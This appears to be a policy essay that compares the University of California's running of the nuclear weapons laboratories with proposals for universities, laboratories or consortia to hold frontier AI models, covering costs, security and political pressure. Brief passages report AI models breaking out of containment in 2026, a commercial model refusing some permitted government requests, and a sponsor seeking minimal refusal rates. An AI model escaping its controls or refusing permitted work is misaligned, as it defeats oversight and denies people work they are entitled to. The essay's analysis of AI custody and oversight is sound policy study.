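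The purchasing scandal of 2002 did UC more harm, although the fraud came to only $3,000 of a $120 million budget. The public remembered an employee who had supposedly tried to buy a customized Ford Mustang with a laboratory card. According to Pelfrey, she had phoned in an order for equipment without knowing that the supplier's old number now belonged to a car salesman, who billed the laboratory $30,000 for a Mustang. Neither the car nor the money changed hands. But UC could not investigate until the FBI had finished, and by then the story had spread. The firing of Glenn Walp and another investigator also made a small fraud look like a cover-up. Browne resigned at the end of the year.

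Senator Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, chaired the subcommittee that funded the laboratory and had long defended UC. In April 2003, at the laboratory's 60th anniversary celebration, he announced that he now favored opening the contract to competition, which he called "tough love." Without his support, UC had no ally powerful enough to prevent a competition. In May, after DOE had decided to hold one, Linton Brooks, a senior DOE official, told the Regents that the department shared the blame and that the science had not suffered. He added that it was hard to see how any organization could have done more to correct the problems.

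Domenici explained himself in a July 2004 letter to the people of Los Alamos, written during the false alarm over two secret disks and reprinted in AIP's *Abraham and Domenici on Los Alamos Investigation* (2004). He wrote that he was spending more and more time defending the laboratory and UC from critics, and that the laboratory now had a reputation in Washington for being "both dysfunctional and untouchable." UC saw its freedom from dismissal and competition as independence, but even Domenici, its closest ally, could see why others considered it immunity. He admitted he did not know whether the latest incident was serious.

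Gardner's refusal to compete had worked for the 1992 contracts, but it would have been useless in 2004, when Lockheed and the University of Texas were preparing to bid. DOE also insisted that any university bring in a partner to run the business side, and it planned to award the contract without negotiation. UC had earlier refused to let a cabinet secretary choose its staff, but it could not resist Congress over the terms of the contract, so it accepted them and bid with three companies. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, called this a "dumb idea" in The UCSD Guardian, and thought that UC was staying mainly out of inertia. Campus groups wanted it to leave altogether, but the Regents ignored them.

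### Where MIT's and Stanford's weapons work went

Protesters had more success at two private universities during the Vietnam War. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, led by the engineer Charles Stark Draper, designed guidance systems for the Navy's Poseidon missile and the Apollo spacecraft. Students demonstrated against the missile work in 1969. A panel led by William Pounds, dean of MIT's management school, advised the university to keep its two big defense laboratories but move them toward civilian problems. Nobody offered enough civilian money for this. In 1970 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, announced that the university would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, which became an independent nonprofit in 1973. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on air defense and was well away from campus.

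Stanford students occupied an electronics laboratory for nine days in April 1969 to protest secret military research. The university ended such research on campus, and its trustees decided to cut ties with the Stanford Research Institute, a nearby contract research organization with many military clients. The institute became independent in 1970.

The weapons work continued at both laboratories. Draper's laboratory stayed in Cambridge, a short walk from MIT, and later designed the guidance for the Trident missiles that American submarines carry today. The Stanford institute, now called SRI International, kept its defense contracts. Both universities ended a damaging quarrel but lost any say over what the laboratories did.

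Some of the protesters had foreseen this. Many at Stanford wanted the university to keep the institute but bar it from war research. Noam Chomsky, a linguist and antiwar campaigner who sat on MIT's panel, argued for keeping the laboratory on campus, where people could see its work and oppose it.

UC's critics would have achieved even less by winning. The government owned Los Alamos and Livermore, so if UC had left in 1970, another operator would have taken over the same buildings and probably most of the same staff. A weapons program may lose some recruits when a university withdraws its name, but it ends only when the government stops funding it.

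### When the laboratories pressed the politicians

The laboratories also put pressure on presidents, most persistently over nuclear testing. A test ban would have ended much of what they did.

| Year | What weapons scientists told politicians | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and Mark Mills told President Eisenhower that more tests would lead to "clean" bombs with little fallout | Eisenhower's interest in a ban cooled, though he suspended testing the next year |
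| 1963 | Teller and Livermore's director, John Foster, warned against a treaty that would allow only underground tests; Los Alamos's director, Norris Bradbury, supported it | The Senate approved the treaty, 80–19 |
| 1978 | The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore told President Carter that warheads might become unreliable without tests | Carter retreated from a lasting ban and never completed a treaty |
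| 1995 | The directors of all three laboratories told President Clinton that they could maintain warheads without tests, given a large program of simulation and experiments | Clinton backed a complete ban |
| 1999 | The three directors told senators that they could not yet be sure the program would fully replace tests | The Senate rejected the treaty, 51–48 |

Harold Agnew, who ran Los Alamos in 1978, later took credit for changing Carter's mind. He may have exaggerated, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff also opposed a nuclear test ban and relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse. Bradbury, by then retired, and two other experienced weapons scientists disagreed with Agnew and wrote to Carter that careful inspection and rebuilding could keep the warheads reliable.

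Presidents need technical advice on such questions, and the directors probably believed what they said, but they also had an interest in the answer. In 1995, they endorsed a ban when it came with a program expected to cost about $4.5 billion a year. UC's defenders had promised that a university would give Washington unbiased advice. UC's contracts protected directors who told a president what he did not want to hear, but also those who lobbied for their laboratories.

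A company-run laboratory behaved no differently. In 1999 the director of Sandia, which Lockheed Martin ran, was at least as skeptical of the test ban as the directors of the two University of California laboratories. Having a second opinion was a better safeguard than having a particular type of operator. In 1963 senators could hear the heads of the two design laboratories contradict each other, and in 1978 Carter at least had Bradbury's letter.

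### Universities under pressure in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has recently put much heavier pressure on universities, mostly by withholding research grants. In April 2025 it demanded changes to Harvard's governance and policies, citing antisemitism on campus. Harvard refused, lost its federal research money and sued. In September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts were illegal retaliation, and her order restored more than $2.6 billion, according to *Appeals court weighs judge’s authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (Casey and Thanawala, 2026).

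The government appealed. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) describes the October 2026 hearing, where a government lawyer argued that the case was a contract dispute for a different court and that "there's no First Amendment right to money." The three judges seemed skeptical. Harvard's lawyer said the administration had in effect asked "where are the various places that we touch Harvard" and cut it off at each one. The administration had also tried to stop Harvard from enrolling international students.

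In the summer of 2025 the administration froze $584 million in grants to UCLA, a UC campus, and demanded $1.2 billion to settle accusations of discrimination. UC's researchers sued together with a national association of professors, but UC itself did not, as Piedmont Exedra's *‘Unlawful coercion’* reports. Judge Rita Lin restored most of the grants within weeks, and in November she barred the government from fining UC or summarily cutting its funds. The government dropped its appeal in February 2026, according to the UCLA Faculty Association's *Trump administration drops appeal of preliminary injunction stopping $1.2b fine to UCLA* (2026).

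Researchers also led a second lawsuit, after federal agencies used keywords about diversity and gender to find and cancel more than 1,000 UC grants. CalMatters' *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California* (2026) puts their value at $2 billion. The government argued that it may choose what to subsidize according to its own view of the public interest. That is partly right, since any sponsor has to choose, but the courts objected to choosing by viewpoint. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal over $150 million of the grants, according to Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration’s appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026). UC thanked the researchers who had sued. In July it had joined 35 other universities in a brief supporting Harvard (Daily Bruin's *UC joins 35 universities supporting Harvard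 against Trump administration* (2026)).

The pressure has continued. Associated Press' *Justice Department finds UCLA law school illegally used race in admissions* (2026) reports that in October the Justice Department announced that UCLA's law school had illegally used race in admissions, after a similar finding against its medical school.

Harvard's endowment of more than $50 billion made it easier for the university to fight. Columbia is also rich, but it agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $220 million to get its grants back. Universities can evidently resist, but so far they have done so with a lot of help from judges and from professors acting on their own.

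These cases also show that universities are vulnerable to political pressure because they depend on the federal government for medical research funding, student aid and visas, as well as for any laboratory they run. This weakness did not show when UC ran the weapons laboratories. If a university held a frontier model, a presidential administration could freeze its cancer research funding to pressure it into using the model as the administration wanted.

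### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person deciding. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen.

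*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts what followed. Judge Lin, who wrote it, had also heard the UCLA case. On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk", shutting it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military projects.

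In August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as essential to national security and as a danger to it. But Hegseth had also blacklisted Anthropic under a second law, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld that decision two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

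That fear has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the military used a different version, which Anthropic could not access after delivery. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon was using the model.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon has not waited for a decision, and by June it had finished about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's systems, according to MeriTalk.

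Anthropic's refusal went further than anything UC attempted. UC's presidents left such decisions to elected leaders and never tried to limit how the government used a warhead. Anthropic was not in a position to overrule an elected government on how to fight, which supporters of the Pentagon can fairly say no private company should do. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one of them. DuPont and AT&T had left on much the same terms without being punished.

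Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, which was worth up to $200 million over two years. The order to contractors was more dangerous because it affected Anthropic's other customers, much as the government's pressure on Harvard had extended beyond its laboratories to its foreign students. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars, but it still went public in November. Its refusal shows that a rich company can say no, but this may not change what the government does with AI, since a rival can supply what the company withholds.

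### Who decides when a model comes out?

Anthropic gave way when the government used a different power. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order creating voluntary checks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department banned all non-US nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Within a day, Anthropic took both models offline for all users.

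On 26 June the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI said the administration had asked it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI complied but said this should not become "the long-term default." Four days later the department lifted its restrictions on both Anthropic models.

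In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who could use new frontier models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official replied that it does not approve releases. Both accounts may be accurate, because a company that has just seen the government shut down a rival's product has good reason to treat a request as an order.

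The officials had a serious reason to intervene. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit, and in April it had limited an earlier version to selected partners. A careful custodian might have chosen the same delay, but the procedure was weak. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both companies wanted written rules instead of case-by-case decisions. The White House completed its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders could not tell whether officials were treating Anthropic, which was suing the government, like its competitors.

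That month the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Patching American systems first has a security rationale, but the request would also delay one of the few expert checks on these models that neither the companies nor Washington controls.

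### Two institutes that could not refuse

A testing body inside a government is much less able to resist political pressure than a company. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within NIST, the federal standards agency, to test frontier models and develop ways to measure their risks. In March 2025, under President Trump, NIST sent the institute's outside research partners new instructions that dropped the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked them to reduce "ideological bias." In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome regulation abroad.

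The center still tests models, and an elected government is entitled to change an agency's priorities. But the institute's staff could only comply or resign, because they worked for the department that was changing the institute's mission. Browne's employees at Los Alamos at least did not work for the secretary who wanted them gone.

Universities can also shut down research without political pressure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it became one of the first academic centers to study the dangers of advanced AI. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty chose not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024. In its final report, the institute attributed the closure to growing friction with the university's administration. The freeze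 began three years before the 2023 public row over an old racist email of Bostrom's, so the row cannot explain it.

Donors were willing to fund the institute's work, and no government had asked Oxford to close it. Academic freedom protected what its researchers wrote, but most of them were on short contracts, so the faculty could close the institute by letting those contracts run out.

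## Testing the proposals for AI against the record

### How far behind are public computers?

A university, national laboratory or group of countries that wanted to build frontier models would need a data center to train them in. In November 2026 the largest working AI data center was Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026). *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, which would put the cost of New Carlisle at a little over $42 billion. A year earlier Epoch AI (2025) had put the typical cost at $29 billion per gigawatt, so New Carlisle's cost could be nearer $30 billion.

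Public and academic computers are much smaller. The table below gives sizes in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips (a 2022 design) that could do the same AI work. The company figures come from Epoch AI, Venado's from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), and those for JUPITER and the gigafactories from Abecassis and colleagues. The conversions assume that a Grace Hopper chip or an AMD chip in El Capitan equals one H100, and that a newer Blackwell chip equals 2.5.

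| Computer | Who runs it | H100 equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado, Los Alamos | Triad, for the US government | 2,560 | Running |
| Isambard-AI, England | University of Bristol | 5,400 | Running |
| JUPITER, Germany | A research center, for a European consortium | 24,000 | Running |
| El Capitan, Livermore | Livermore's operator, for the US government | 44,000 | Running |
| Solstice, Argonne | The University of Chicago's company, for the US government | 250,000 | Planned |
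| One EU "gigafactory" | A public-private consortium | 250,000 | Planned |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 820,000 | Running |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle, for OpenAI | 5.1 million | Planned for late 2028 |

New Carlisle has about 150 times the computing power of Isambard-AI, which cost £225 million. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024. If that continued, the largest company site would grow elevenfold in the time it took a laboratory to order and install a computer, assuming that took two years.

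The National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation has run as a pilot since 2024, gives researchers time on existing public computers and on equipment that companies contribute. Its planners asked for $2.6 billion over six years, which at Van Nieuwerburgh's price would buy about 63 megawatts, or 6% of New Carlisle. Los Alamos expects to have two new machines, Mission and Vision, fully working in 2027 and 2028. They will run physics simulations as well as AI, according to Bennet's *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2026). If Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* is right, OpenAI will have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s in the same state in late 2028.

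Europe has the most ambitious public plans. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen spoke of seven gigafactories costing about €30 billion. On the table's assumptions, they would equal about 1.75 million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone already has about 1.7 million. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, calculated that a European laboratory would need 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units to compete by 2026. Each unit contains two Blackwell chips, so 200,000 units equal about a million H100s. That was a good forecast of the largest single site, but the leading companies use several sites.

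These comparisons somewhat overstate the gap in training capacity, because companies use much of their equipment to serve customers and a single training run may occupy only part of a site. But no university could close the gap from its own budget. The entire $19 million in the University of California's (UC) AI grant program would buy less than half a megawatt of capacity.

Pay is a smaller expense, but an awkward one for a university. Full professors at American research universities earn less than $200,000 a year on average, while OpenAI's stock awards alone reportedly averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A hundred researchers at that rate would cost $150 million a year, which is little compared with a $42 billion campus. But few universities could pay a young engineer eight times as much as their senior professors without a faculty revolt. A federally funded research and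 development center (FFRDC) has more freedom to set pay, although the Department of Energy (DOE) used to approve the higher salaries at UC's laboratories individually.

### What the Genesis Mission already does

Los Alamos, a laboratory that universities help to run, already holds a company's AI model. In August 2025 it announced that it was running OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer, which it had moved to a classified network. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine for work such as studying how plutonium ages. OpenAI still owns the model and the government owns the computer, while Triad, the consortium that runs Los Alamos, guards the copy.

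A copy like this goes out of date quickly. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install "o1 or another o-series model". Seven months later, when Los Alamos announced that o3 was working, OpenAI had already been selling its next flagship, GPT-5, for three weeks.

President Trump launched a much larger partnership, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and hopes to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department is connecting its supercomputers, experimental facilities and data in a single platform (Department of Energy 2025, *The Genesis Mission*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the 24 organizations that have collaboration agreements with the department (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*). Los Alamos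 and Sandia lead 13 projects under the mission, which Horwath (2026) values at $5 billion in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*.

The government paid companies to work on nuclear weapons, but companies are helping to pay for Genesis. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The contributions will probably cost the companies less than that, because they set the prices of their own computing credits.

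Companies also do much of the work. In one $293 million funding round, DOE required every large team to include a private partner. Wilkinson reports that more companies took part in the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits. Neil Narang, a UC political scientist who helps run IGCC, nevertheless called UC the "premier, indispensable partner" for Genesis. UC is useful, but what OpenAI and Nvidia supply would be harder to replace.

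DOE is also building some models of its own. Staff from all 17 national laboratories are assembling a shared library of them, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet. In August 2026 the department started a program to publish the weights of models for science, so those weights will not need guarding. The company Arcee AI leads development of the first model, Genesis-Science-1, and laboratory scientists supply reviewed scientific material, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026).

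Genesis shows that companies will trust a government laboratory with a copy of a valuable model. But it doesn't show that a laboratory could take over a model, because the companies keep their own copies and decide what to build next. Laboratories that depend on the companies' gifts could also find it awkward to publish bad news about the companies' products. Darío Gil, the DOE official in charge of Genesis, has also had to deny reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

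### A university consortium is asked to hold one model

Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion weights, so good at finding software flaws that selling it widely would be dangerous. Congress asks five universities to hold the weights and let only vetted scientists and network defenders use the model. The numbers in this example are assumptions unless they come from a named source.

Congress would first have to settle who owns the weights. If the company kept them, as OpenAI does with the model on Venado, it could run other copies elsewhere, and the universities would only have added another place from which the weights could be stolen. In this example the government therefore buys the weights and the company deletes its copies. A fair price would at least cover the cost of training, which Abecassis and colleagues projected at $1.1 billion for the leading run of 2026.

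An inspector would find the deletion hard to confirm, because any of a company's suppliers might have kept a backup. Anthropic, for instance, uses data centers that belong to Amazon, SpaceXAI and Fluidstack, according to Epoch AI.

The universities would guard the weights at an isolated site away from their campuses. A year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,800 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. Twenty posts for guards and network monitors would take 100 people. Another 100 could run the computers, test the model and vet its users.

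The number of chips the site needs depends on how many people use the model at once. If 15,000 people, about the number of scientists at the national laboratories, were allowed to query it and a tenth of them did so at the same time, the site would have to handle 1,500 sessions. If each eight-chip server handled ten sessions, the site would need 150 servers, which would draw 2.25 megawatts at 15 kilowatts each.

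| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 people at $250,000 each, including benefits | $50 million |
| Servers and data center | 2.25 megawatts at $41 million per megawatt, replaced every four years | $23 million |
| Extra security construction | $200 million over 20 years | $10 million |
| Electricity | 30% more for cooling, at $80 per megawatt-hour | $2 million |
| Total | | $85 million |

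The federal government would have to pay, because UC's AI grant program could keep the site open for less than three months. But the $85 million cost is less than the budget of the Software Engineering Institute, an existing FFRDC. Even if the real costs were twice the estimates, guarding the model for a year would cost less than a sixth as much as training it. Universities could therefore afford custody with a sponsor's help, though they could not afford to build the model.

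A panel of university and government experts would decide who may query the model. It would have to limit and record each person's use, because someone who collected enough of the model's answers could train another model to imitate it. The sponsor might also want the model changed after buying it. According to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a system with "minimal refusal rates". If the sponsor could order such changes, it could remove the safeguards on a model the universities were supposed to guard. The contract should require new safety tests and the panel's approval before anyone alters the weights.

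The site's director should be able to switch the model off at once, on her own authority, because she can easily switch it on again. Releasing the weights is irreversible, and deleting the only copy would destroy something worth more than $1 billion. The government should make both of those decisions, after an independent safety board gives its written opinion. The universities would not have a vote, on the principle that David Gardner defended as UC's president. They would have the right to object publicly and to leave on a year's notice, as UC once could. This keeps unelected professors from deciding who gets a dangerous technology, though it may seem a small role for five great universities.

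Other models would probably overtake this one within months. Abecassis and colleagues put open models about three months behind the best closed ones in some abilities and more than six months behind in general. If someone published an equally capable hacking model after six months, the government would by then have spent about $43 million on custody and at least $1.1 billion on the weights. The delay might be worth that money if defenders had used the model to fix the flaws it found. Once the equivalent model was public, guarding the old copy would protect hardly anyone, and the government could give it to researchers or delete it.

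If governments stopped everyone from publishing such models, the universities might have to guard the old one for decades. The decision to stop guarding it should therefore depend on what outsiders can already do, not on the model's age.

Keeping up with the frontier would cost the universities far more than custody. The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues projects that the leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, or about 33 and 78 times the yearly cost of custody. So the universities would have to wait for a company to hand over a newer model. A company that expected to have to sell every dangerous model at cost would have little reason to build one, or might avoid tests that would show a model was dangerous.

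### Five designs and four tests

The table rates five designs as poor, weak, fair or good. "University custody" here means that universities hold the weights at their own institutions and on their own responsibility. The government owned Los Alamos and set its mission, so UC's record there counts mainly as evidence about FFRDCs.

| Design | Security | Safety | Openness | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
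| University custody | Poor: break-ins at academic supercomputers | Weak: Texas A&M's unreported infections | Good: the Franck report | Weak: Columbia's settlement |
| FFRDC | Fair: isolated networks, but also Wen Ho Lee | Fair: resident inspectors at Los Alamos | Fair: Ray Kidder's report, but also James Doyle's dismissal | Fair: John Browne's refusal to fire staff |
| International consortium | Weak: theft of Urenco's centrifuge designs | Weak: the leaking pipes at Pirbright | Fair: CERN's published research | Good: Intelsat's voting rules |
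| State project | Fair: intelligence and police powers, but also Edward Snowden | Weak: Mayak | Poor: decades of silence about Mayak | Poor: Truman's hydrogen bomb decision |
| Companies under outside inspection | Weak: Linwei Ding's theft from Google | Fair: Rockwell's conviction | Weak: OpenAI's old exit agreements | Fair: Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms |

**Security.** FFRDCs and state projects do best because they can keep a model on isolated machines behind armed guards and have no customers to serve, but the evidence for rating them above companies is thin. Lee made his tapes at an FFRDC, Snowden copied his files from an agency that specializes in secrecy, and nobody can count undetected thefts. Ding did not take model weights, and no theft of a leading American company's private weights has become public.

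The academic supercomputers that hackers broke into in 2020 were never meant to hold secrets. The break-ins are good evidence against storing a dangerous model in an ordinary university computing center, but not against storing it at a purpose-built site. A university that built such a site with federal money would be running something very like a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC).

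An international consortium has to trust every partner's vetting. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs belonging to Urenco, the uranium enrichment consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Pakistan used the designs to enrich uranium for its bomb. This is the closest precedent for a shared AI laboratory losing its secrets, but a company working for a single government could have hired Khan just as easily.

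**Safety.** Companies rate as highly as FFRDCs on safety only if inspectors have legal powers. Rockwell's conviction over Rocky Flats shows that a government can punish a company for unsafe work, which is harder to do to one of its own departments. But the FBI raided Rocky Flats only after decades of contamination, so the case is weaker evidence that a government can prevent the harm. AI companies also have no resident inspectors yet.

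Los Alamos has had outside inspectors for years. They found real hazards under two operators, but they couldn't prevent the near miss in 2011 or make the Department of Energy hand over documents in 2026. Their success also depends on an agency that Congress can leave without members.

The evidence against the other designs is more remote from AI. Texas A&M's failure to report infections involved biology laboratories at a single university. A jointly governed AI laboratory might divide its duties more clearly than the tenants at Pirbright did. Mayak was a plutonium factory in a dictatorship, whereas a state AI project in a democracy would face courts, newspapers and opposition politicians. Aldermaston, which the British government ran, had a much better record than Mayak.

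Universities do best on openness because their staff expect to publish and argue. James Franck's group at Chicago could write its report even in wartime, but the government ignored it and kept it secret until after the war. A university that held the weights of a dangerous AI model would also have to accept some of the secrecy that its professors dislike.

Kidder had protection that Doyle lacked, because members of Congress had asked for his report. CERN publishes its results because governments gave it no military work, so it is weak evidence about how an international laboratory would handle secrets. The Soviet Union's silence about Mayak is an extreme case of state secrecy, but Britain's auditors can at least report that the records of its Atomic Weapons Establishment are incomplete.

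OpenAI has dropped the agreements that stopped former staff from criticizing it, and in 2026 several companies disclosed break-ins by their models. Inspection would help the public only if inspectors could publish what they found. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the government and the companies were working on safety measures in secret. An inspector bound by such secrecy might make the models safer, but outsiders would have to take the inspector's word for it.

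**Political pressure.** Intelsat is the best evidence that partners can restrain a dominant country, but its satellites were not weapons, and the United States wanted other countries' telephone traffic. An AI consortium with all its chips in the United States would depend on the US government's willingness to obey the rules.

Outsiders may not regard such a consortium as independent. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. China could see a partnership of America's allies in the same way. If it did, the partnership would be less likely to end a race, though no easier for a president to misuse.

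Harvard's legal victory in 2025 is a good reason to rate universities as "weak" rather than "poor", and Columbia's settlement shows why they rate no higher. Neither case involved a dangerous technology, and judges might give the government more latitude in one that did.

Browne's refusal shows the value of employing the staff, but it was a single confrontation, and Congress later forced UC to compete for its contracts. Anthropic refused the Pentagon but took two models offline within a day of the Commerce Department restricting them. Companies can resist some demands, but a poorer company might not be able to afford the losses.

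Truman overruled most of his atomic energy commissioners when he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. People who trust elected leaders more than experts can reasonably count that in favor of state control. The rating is poor because the test is whether a custodian can refuse an improper order, and a government department has the least protection if it tries.

The ratings should not be added up, because a poor rating for security could outweigh three good ones if a model were dangerous enough, while openness should count for more when a model is safe to publish. FFRDCs look the most balanced partly because their long history provides examples on both sides. They have also never had to build a product that the public wants, as today's companies do to pay for their chips.

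### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private firms lead its development, and that software is harder to detect than a bomb factory. Hatz replies that the history is useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The differences in customers, materials and competitors matter especially for custody.

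The government was the only lawful American customer for nuclear weapons, so it could pay DuPont a one-dollar fee, or contract with UC at no gain and no loss, without taking a commercial product away from either. AI companies have hundreds of millions of users and raise their own money. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the planned build-out of American AI data centers will take an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% in its most expensive year, and the government paid for all of it. To put OpenAI on DuPont's terms, the government would have to replace the company's private funding or persuade its investors to accept much smaller profits.

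The old contracts were also easier to enforce because the government was the only customer. An operator that lost Los Alamos could not sell warheads to somebody else, whereas Anthropic kept its other customers when it lost the Pentagon as a customer. This makes AI companies more independent than the nuclear contractors were, which has both benefits and drawbacks. Award fees of a few million dollars barely motivated the weapons laboratories, and would matter even less to a company with billions in sales.

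Plutonium was scarce, so the Atomic Energy Commission could control the bomb by controlling the material. A model's weights are easy to copy. Chips are scarcer, but companies buy them by the hundred thousand for ordinary business, and the same chips can be used to recommend films or to train a dangerous model. A government could still license the largest data centers, but that wouldn't stop a thief from running a stolen model on a few servers.

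The Atomic Energy Commission also had no rivals selling nuclear weapons, so when it restricted a warhead design, Americans could not buy a similar one elsewhere. Users of an AI model, by contrast, can switch to a competitor the same day. Putting one company's model into custody would therefore do little to reduce the danger if other companies sold or published models that were nearly as capable. For custody to have the effect it had at Los Alamos, the rules would have to cover every frontier developer, including those in China.
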